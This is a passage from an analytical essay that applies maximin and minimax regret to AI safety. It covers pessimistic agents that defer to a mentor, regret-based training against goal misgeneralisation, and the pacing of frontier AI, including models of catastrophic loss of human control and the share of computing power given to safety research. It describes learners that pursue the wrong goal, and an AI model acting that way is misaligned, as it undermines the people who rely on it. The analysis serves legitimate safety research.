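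Choosing β is also difficult. If w is one in a million, keeping the chance of causing E below 1 per cent requires a β of 0.99999999. A complicated event may have a far smaller w, and designers who can't describe the event can't work out its w. Some β is high enough for any event that meets the conditions, but nobody can check that a particular β covers a failure they haven't imagined. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long time first, which could make the true model, and the doom model along with it, much more probable before the agent takes over.

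A sufficiently pessimistic agent leaves every unprecedented event to its mentor, including good ones such as the first cure for a disease. If the mentor does something new and the rewards continue, this refutes the corresponding doom model, and the agent can do the same thing later. This is partly why the agent defers less over time. Cohen and Hutter prove that the chance of deferring approaches zero and that, in the long run, the agent performs at least as well as its mentor, but they give no limit on how long this takes.

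The agent can also surpass its mentor. In one of their examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which pays 1, and tails, which pays ½. The agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time, however high β is. They argue informally that an agent with β at 0.99 could outperform people by using patterns that people overlook but are 99 per cent likely to be real. That seems plausible, but they prove only that the agent will at least match the mentor.

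This agent is much safer than the quantilizer if the mentor never causes disasters, but its advantage is less clear if the mentor occasionally does. The theorem covers only unprecedented disasters, so it doesn't rule out the agent causing a kind of disaster that has already happened.

### Training in the environments with the most regret

Minimax regret has had more use in training. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards, usually in thousands of simulated environments called levels. Researchers normally draw the levels from a fixed distribution and train the learner to maximise its average reward. Michael Dennis and colleagues proposed a different method in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020). A second program, the adversary, proposes levels where the learner has the most regret, meaning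 it falls furthest short of the best achievable result. When the learner masters a level, its regret there drops and the adversary moves on to others. If the two programs reach an equilibrium, the learner's policy, or rule for choosing an action in each situation, achieves minimax regret.

An adversary that sought low rewards instead would tend to propose impossible levels, such as a maze with no route to the exit. Every policy scores zero in that maze, so the learner gains nothing from it. Regret there is also zero, so an adversary seeking high regret does not choose the maze, just as a disaster that strikes both systems equally adds no regret to the regret table.

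In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) use this method against goal misgeneralisation, in which a learner keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. In their main example, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that is nearly always in the top left corner. A mouse that learns to go to the corner does almost as well in training as one that learns to go to the cheese. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the cheese is elsewhere in one maze in 1,000, ignoring the cheese lowers the average reward by at most 0.001, and ordinary training may never correct the mistake. If the cheese is always elsewhere when people use the program, the loss could be close to 1.

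A policy can provably come within ε of the highest average reward and still pursue the wrong goal, if the levels that distinguish that goal from the intended one make up no more than ε of the total. Minimax regret rules this out. The mouse sees the whole maze, so some policy is best in every maze and its largest regret is zero. A policy whose largest regret is within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in every maze, whatever mixture of mazes it meets later.

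They tested this in three small grid worlds, varying the share of training levels that separate the goals from one in 100,000 to one in 10, with zero and 100 per cent for comparison. Ordinary training learned the right goal only when that share was fairly high:

| Task | Intended goal | Goal the learner may pursue instead | Share needed by ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | About 10% |
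| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

In Cheese in the Corner, every version of regret-based training succeeded when the share of separating levels was 1 per cent, and some succeeded at lower shares. The most advanced version, which edits levels to make similar ones and calculates regret exactly, avoided the wrong goal in all three tasks at every positive share tested. When the share was zero, the simpler adversary had no separating levels to replay, but the editing adversary could still prevent the failure if its edits could create some, for instance by moving the cheese out of the corner.

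Calculating regret exactly required an algorithm that solves each maze. Without one, the programs estimated regret as the learner's best result so far on that level minus its latest results. This worked badly in Keys and Chests. Levels that separate the goals have few chests, so the learner seldom does well there by chance. Its best result is therefore low, which makes its regret look small when it is actually large. With this estimate, the editing method did worse than ordinary training. Nobody can compute the best possible result in a hospital or a stock market, so such errors are likely to be a serious obstacle outside grid worlds.

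The theory also requires that training include the unusual levels and reward the right behaviour in them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that reward functions are often wrong in such corner cases. Their method helps when the learner picks up the wrong goal from a correct reward, but not when the designers have left something out of the reward, which is the case quantilizers address.

### When some regret can't be removed

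The mouse could avoid all regret because it could see the whole maze. In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) describe a learner that can't see everything it needs. Some levels are T-shaped mazes with the goal hidden at one end of the crossbar. The learner gets 1 for choosing the correct end and −1 for choosing the wrong one. It can't do better than guess, which earns 0 on average, so its regret is 1 however long it trains. The other levels are ordinary mazes with a reward of 0.9 for reaching the exit, so regret there never exceeds 0.9.

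| Largest regret | T-shaped mazes | Ordinary mazes | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses in T-shaped mazes, solves ordinary ones | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Guesses in T-shaped mazes, fails ordinary ones | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |

Minimax regret ranks the two policies equally, although the first is plainly better. In practice, the adversary makes this worse by repeatedly proposing T-shaped mazes, where regret is highest, so the learner hardly ever sees an ordinary one. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation. A similar problem could arise if training included faults the learner could not detect. The adversary would concentrate on those faults, and the learner would get little practice preventing the failures it could have learned to prevent.

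Their refinement breaks the tie in stages. They find a minimax-regret policy, then fix what it does in every situation that can arise in the levels the adversary chose. They remove those levels, let a new adversary find the largest regret in the rest, and train the learner only in situations it can tell apart from the earlier ones. They repeat this until no levels remain. They prove that each stage keeps the regret already achieved on earlier levels and never raises the largest regret on the levels that remain. For example, learning to solve ordinary mazes doesn't change what the learner does in T-shaped ones, so the original limit on regret still holds.

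The refinement can't resolve a conflict between two levels that look the same to the learner but call for different actions, because the learner must act in the remaining level as it did in the earlier one.

In one test, the learner had to pull the correct lever out of 64, for a reward of 1 if right and −1 if wrong. The adversary could hide the answer, which made the rewards ten times as large. When the answer was hidden, a learner trained with standard minimax regret and one trained with the refinement both guessed correctly about 1.5 per cent of the time, which is the best possible. When the answer was visible, the refined learner was always right, while the standard one did little better than chance because it had almost never practised with a visible answer.

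In another test, simulated robots had to walk, but the adversary could instead set a task that required an action the robot had no way of knowing. The average scores on ordinary walking were:

| Training method | Ant | Cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard minimax regret | −50 | −19 | 67 | 126 |
| Lowest reward | −49 | −16 | 86 | 148 |
| Refined minimax regret | 257 | 321 | 193 | 344 |

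Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to contain regret that no policy could remove. They say such regret hasn't been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because a single policy could often do well on every level. Imperfect estimates of regret also hid the problem, so it may become more common as the estimates improve. The guarantees hold only if training reaches an equilibrium, which it may not. The method also requires knowing which situations can arise in which levels. In practice, the researchers run a few stages instead of continuing until no levels remain.

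### Preparing a few policies in advance

Sometimes regret remains because one policy has to serve in several different environments. If people will know which environment they face before they act, they can prepare more than one. Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, published in August 2026, study how to choose the best k policies in advance. They give the example of a rescue team that will learn which roads are blocked just before it sets out. It can't train for every possible layout, but it might rehearse two or three plans. Suppose there are three layouts and three plans:

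| Regret | Layout 1 | Layout 2 | Layout 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern plan | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| Central plan | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Southern plan | 8 | 3 | 0 |

If the team rehearses only one plan, it should be the central one, which has a largest regret of 5. If it rehearses two, they should be the northern and southern plans, because the team can then use the better one in each layout, and its largest regret falls to 2. With all three, the regret is zero. The best single plan isn't in the best pair, so the team has to choose the plans together instead of starting with the best one and adding another.

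Finding the best set is hard even when k is 1. Lutz and colleagues show this by turning satisfiability problems into choices of policy. A satisfiability problem asks whether each variable in a formula can be set to true or false so that every clause is satisfied. Each clause becomes an environment, and each variable becomes a step at which the policy chooses true or false. A policy has zero regret in every environment exactly when its choices satisfy every clause. No known method solves all satisfiability problems quickly, so an algorithm for finding minimax-regret policies may take impractically long on some problems.

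The KAPS algorithm searches through ways of grouping the environments and finds a policy for each group. It skips any branch that can't improve on the best answer so far. In 13 test problems with a single policy and a five-minute limit, it found the lowest regret reported by any method in 11, and its regret was 0.01 higher than the lowest in the other two. It proved its answer optimal in nine problems, while the only other method that could prove optimality did so in three.

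Adding a second policy consistently produced the largest fall in regret. It removed all the regret in a power-management problem and in a game about crossing a frozen lake, and reduced it substantially in the other problems. Preparing two policies may therefore be enough when each one needs its own testing or approval, as a reactor's software does. But the benefit depends on identifying the environment before choosing a policy, so people can't switch in time if they discover a hidden fault only when the system fails.

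## How fast to develop frontier AI when every course could end badly

Governments have to decide how fast companies should develop frontier AI, the most capable models being built, before anyone knows how dangerous those models are. Developing them too fast or too slowly could lead to many deaths.

### The maximin argument for slowing down

Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, argues that policymakers can follow maximin when a new technology brings a non-trivial risk of catastrophe and the probabilities are uncertain. For AI, he thinks, that means meaningful regulation now. He is replying to critics of regulation who say governments should ignore catastrophic risks from AI because nobody can quantify them. He adds that an analyst can make a rough estimate by multiplying the chance that researchers build AI more capable than people, the chance that its goals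 conflict with human interests, and the chance that humanity then dies out. If these were 50, 40 and 50 per cent, the risk of extinction by this route would be 10 per cent.

Maximin alone can't support this argument. Suppose regulation halves the chance of a catastrophe. Under maximin this counts as no improvement, as with the backup at Sizewell B, because only a policy that rules the catastrophe out improves the worst case. Tokson supported SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers and that the governor later vetoed. The case for such a bill depends on how much it lowers the risk, and judging that requires at least a rough probability. Tokson also concedes that regulation might be unjustified if the benefits it impedes probably outweigh the harms, a comparison that maximin doesn't include.

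Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) go further in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, arguing that the precautionary principle and the right to life already oblige states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. Even if they are right, that doesn't settle how strictly states must act. The right to life might also count in favour of AI that speeds up medicine.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) fits maximin better. It proposes conservative limits on AI development because nobody can reliably predict when models will become dangerous. The limits would apply worldwide because anyone who built superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would threaten everyone. If the agreement worked, it would remove the worst case rather than just make it less likely.

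### Deaths from delay and a less careful rival

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and ageing. Suppose people now have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 if they stopped ageing. If launching superintelligence kills everyone with probability x, it raises average life expectancy when

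(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40, or x below about 97 per cent.

If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Bostrom compares average outcomes rather than using maximin. His patient could die on the operating table or from the disease, so the worst outcome is the same with or without surgery, and maximin can't be used to choose between the two options. The 97 per cent figure applies to a choice between launching now and never launching.

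In Bostrom's basic model of waiting for safer AI, one person in 40 dies each year before the launch. A year's delay then raises average life expectancy if it cuts the risk of catastrophe from 20 per cent to below about 18 per cent. Someone with only five years left would need the risk to fall to about 2 per cent, so the old and the young can reasonably want different dates. But the world's actual death rate, 170,000 people a day, is only about 0.8 per cent of the population a year, compared with 2.5 per cent in the model. At that rate, a short delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from 20 to about 19.5 per cent. The case for waiting a year or two is therefore stronger than the basic model implies.

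In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best course is often to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers can learn most by studying the real system. This would require governments to be able to stop at that point. He also lists ways a pause could backfire. Work might move to less scrupulous developers or secret military programmes, computer hardware might accumulate and make later progress explosive, and enforcement might push societies towards totalitarianism.

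Winter and Bullock (2026) raise similar objections to the catastrophe argument in *Radical Optionality*. They accept in theory that even a small chance of an infinite loss outweighs a finite benefit. But they argue that authoritarian states would almost certainly continue AI research if democracies restricted it, and that powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. They doubt that the risks are "more infinite" than the benefits.

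### When both courses include a catastrophe

Suppose a country must choose between fast and slow development, and either could end in a catastrophe with a payoff of −1,000:

| Payoff | Fast development goes wrong | A careless rival could take the lead | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go fast | −1,000 | 80 | 100 |
| Slow down | 50 | −1,000 | 60 |

Maximin can't separate the two options because both have a worst payoff of −1,000. Minimax regret favours going fast, which has a largest regret of 1,050, compared with 1,080 for slowing down, but only because the 80 in the table is more than the 50. If the 50 were 90, it would favour slowing down. The choice therefore depends on ordinary benefits that are tiny compared with either catastrophe.

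Showing that one catastrophe is much worse than the other can restore a clear ranking. Someone who cares about future generations may think extinction far worse than the deaths from a delay. Bostrom counts only people alive today in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and he acknowledges in the preface to the online version that an overall verdict would have to consider other factors. Haggstrom still objects in *Full speed ahead* that the paper argues for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent. But counting future generations favours caution only if slowing down doesn't make extinction more likely, through a rival's AI or an engineered pandemic.

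The choice also depends on whether going fast would stop the rival from causing a disaster. If a careless rival would cause one whatever this country did, the 80 in the table becomes −1,000. Maximin still ranks the options equally, but minimax regret now strongly favours slowing down, which has a largest regret of 40, compared with 1,050 for going fast. The argument from rivalry therefore requires evidence that staying ahead would prevent the rival's catastrophe.

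An enforceable agreement could also remove the rival from the table. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) uses game theory to argue that a moratorium can serve a state's own interest, depending on its capacity, the size of the winner's advantage and the uncertainty. A simple example shows how this can happen. Two equally capable states can race for a prize worth 100 to the winner, and a catastrophe would cost each of them 1,000. Assume that the chance of catastrophe is the same whether one state races or both do. The average payoffs to one state are:

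| Chance of catastrophe | Both race | It races alone | It stops, the other races | Both stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −2.5 | 45 | −50 | 0 |
| 10% | −55 | −10 | −100 | 0 |

If the danger is 5 per cent, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both stopped. At 10 per cent, a state that expects the other to stop does better by stopping too, so an agreement could last if each could verify that the other was complying. The switch happens at 1 in 11, or at 1 in 6 if the prize is twice as large. But this ranking again depends on probabilities, and two governments that disagreed about whether the danger was 5 or 10 per cent would disagree about whether a state should stop when it expects the other to.

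### Pacing proposals and a laboratory's computing power

Most current proposals would slow or redirect development without banning it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) describes several. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed minimum shares of computing power for customers and for transparent safety research, limits on the models that companies use for research, and a monthly ceiling on risk. In September Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued for using the time gained from slower development to do safety research. That month, six AI and chip companies also committed in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to monitoring their models' capabilities and alignment, with internal teams, independent auditors and oversight by a board committee. The accord doesn't require companies to set aside computing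 power for safety research.

Gan's question is where extra computing power for safety should come from. The model follows one laboratory through an 18-month "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate coding and ends when it outperforms the top human experts. At full speed the laboratory gives 50 per cent of its computing power to capability research, 5 per cent to safety research and 45 per cent to customers. The catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Its hazard, or chance per month if it hasn't happened yet, is

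[h(F) + k(F) · (rate at which F grows)] · e^(−S),

where F is capability and S is safety knowledge. The term h(F) is the danger of spending a month at a given capability, and k(F) is the danger of moving to a higher one. Slower development gives researchers more time to learn before each new level, but it also means more months of exposure at each level.

The regulator limits the services that customers lose to 11.5 per cent of what they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. It then looks for the lowest chance of catastrophe. In the rules below, all the extra safety work comes out of customers' share, so no new capability arrives late:

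| Share for safety research | Full-speed risk of 75% | Full-speed risk of 25% | Full-speed risk of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.8% throughout | 57.7% | 16.3% | 3.1% |
| Over a third at first, falling to 5% | 51.0% | 13.8% | 2.6% |

Spending early works better because the knowledge gained protects against everything that follows. Customers also lose less while computing power is scarce and models are weaker.

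These figures are the outputs of assumed scenarios, not estimates of the real risk. In Gan's model the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the total hazard over the period. Early spending cuts H by 49 per cent in both scenarios, so the falls from 75 to 51 per cent and from 25 to 14 per cent are the same result at different starting levels of risk. The 75 per cent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan sets the productivity of safety research by assuming that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk from 75 to 40 per cent. If the pause lowered it only to 50 per cent, early spending would reduce the risk to 58 per cent instead of 51.

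Gan concludes that customers should give up computing power for extra safety research only in some cases. Slowing capability research delays the day when the laboratory can give that research's computing power to customers. The more of it they could use, the more the delay harms them, and the stronger the case for taking computing power for safety work from their current share instead. If capability research already uses more than about 64 per cent of the computing power, cutting it causes less delay, and the safety work should draw on that research's share. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show that at least 73 per cent of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers, though that includes serving free users and some safety work. On those figures, Gan says, the computing power for extra safety research should come from slowing capability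 research.

### Committing before anyone knows how safety research works

The calculations so far assume that the regulator knows how safety research works. Gan uses minimax regret for the case in which it doesn't, and considers 13 possible safety technologies. They differ, for example, in how productive safety research is, whether its results carry over fully to stronger models, and whether danger continues after the takeoff period. In some of the 13, safety work also makes AI more capable, which Gan calls spillover.

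The regulator must choose fixed shares that meet its limits on lost services and delay under all 13 technologies. Regret is the chance of catastrophe under the chosen shares minus the lowest chance that the regulator could have achieved with fixed shares if it had known the technology. Gan's computer search covers 11,804 combinations of shares. If customers can use all the computing power that capability research eventually frees, the best choice is 50 per cent for capability research, 14.5 per cent for safety and 35.5 per cent for customers. Some of the results are:

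| Safety technology | Chance of catastrophe | Regret, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 58.1% | 0.0 |
| Safety research is a quarter as productive | 96.8% | 0.0 |
| Danger continues after the takeoff period | 99.3% | 0.0 |
| Spillover | 58.7% | 5.4 |
| Spillover, and safety research also gains from growing computing power | 36.2% | 5.9 |

The worst regret is 5.9 points. If customers can't use the freed computing power, the best choice cuts capability research to 41 per cent and has a worst regret of 4.9 points. In the ten technologies without spillover, regret is at most 0.28 points at every budget Gan tests. Without spillover, the technology changes how much safety research achieves but not how much customers lose because of it. The same shares therefore fit within the regulator's budget in every case, and nearly the same ones are always best.

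With spillover, raising the safety share to 14.5 per cent speeds up capability research by about 2 per cent, so customers get better models sooner and lose fewer services overall. A regulator who knew this could choose more safety research within the same limit. One who doesn't know has to choose shares that would meet the limit without spillover. Most of the regret comes from the safety research this rules out, because the spillover itself raises the risk only from 58.1 to 58.7 per cent. Finding out whether spillover exists would remove all 5.9 points of the worst regret, whereas finding out whether safety research is unproductive would remove none.

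A regulator can have zero regret and still face a 99.3 per cent chance of catastrophe, because none of the affordable rules does better. Measuring regret in percentage points also hides large relative differences in the chance of survival when catastrophe is nearly certain. Lowering the risk from 99.2 to 98.4 per cent doubles the chance of survival but reduces regret by less than one point.

Gan holds the two hazard functions, h and k, fixed across all 13 technologies, so the regulator is unsure how well safety research works but certain how danger grows with capability. Advanced AI isn't harmless in any of the 13, and danger never jumps at an unexpected level of capability. Gan models rivals only as a 12-month limit on delay, so they can't become more reckless when the laboratory slows down. In a separate analysis with a known technology, Gan varies the timing and sources of the danger and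 finds little effect on who should pay, but the regret calculation doesn't include those variations.

Adding a less dangerous world to the list wouldn't by itself show whether the sacrifice was worthwhile. The calculation caps lost services but doesn't count them as regret, so the regulator can use the whole allowance however small the danger is. Using it all early lowers the risk by 24 percentage points when the full-speed risk is 75 per cent, but by only 2.4 points when it is 5 per cent. The dispute over pacing is largely about which of those worlds we are in and how much we should give up, and the minimax-regret calculation doesn't settle either question.

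### Building the capacity to act later

Winter and Bullock propose "radical optionality" in response to this uncertainty, on behalf of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation. Governments would avoid overregulating AI now while rapidly building the capacity to regulate it later. Bullock (2026) puts whistleblower protections, reporting requirements and transparency rules first, and also wants governments to hire more experts. These measures would cost public money but hardly slow innovation. The proposal is "radical" in its budget. Winter and Bullock think the stakes are high enough to justify almost unlimited spending, even on measures with a 95 per cent chance of being wasted.

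Minimax regret supports much of this. If AI progress stalls, the regret from preparing is the money spent, but a government that hasn't prepared could have far greater regret if dangerous AI arrives. An almost unlimited budget is harder to defend, because when several possible catastrophes each seem to justify one, Sunstein's warning about exhausting a society's resources applies.

But preparing still involves a choice between going fast and slowing down, because companies keep developing AI at nearly full speed in the meantime. The strategy therefore relies on a warning that comes early enough to act on. Winter and Bullock acknowledge that preparation may no longer be enough if serious dangers are appearing and transformative AI, which would change society as much as the industrial revolution did, is imminent. They don't give a trigger comparable to the water levels in London's flood plan,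 and Bullock admits that people may disagree about when AI is advanced enough to need regulating.

Their strongest argument for preparing early also counts against waiting to restrict AI. They say governments can't wait until the danger is obvious, because they need years to recruit experts and set up secure testing. An international agreement would probably take years too. If negotiating and verifying one took three years, and the takeoff lasted 18 months as in Gan's scenario, a government that began when the takeoff did would finish 18 months after it ended.

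Winter and Bullock's case for holding back also depends on judgements about likelihood. They think new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run, and that a treaty banning frontier AI has no realistic chance in the near future. Past benefits are weak evidence about extinction, because nobody would be left to record a technology that had killed everyone. They may be right about the treaty, but governments can make one more realistic by starting to negotiate.

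Bullock argues that people who want strict regulation now should still prefer this strategy to the status quo, and that companies may prefer a competent regulator to a hasty one. That seems right for reporting rules and expert staff. Governments could make the strategy more credible by publishing in advance which test results or incidents would lead them to restrict development.
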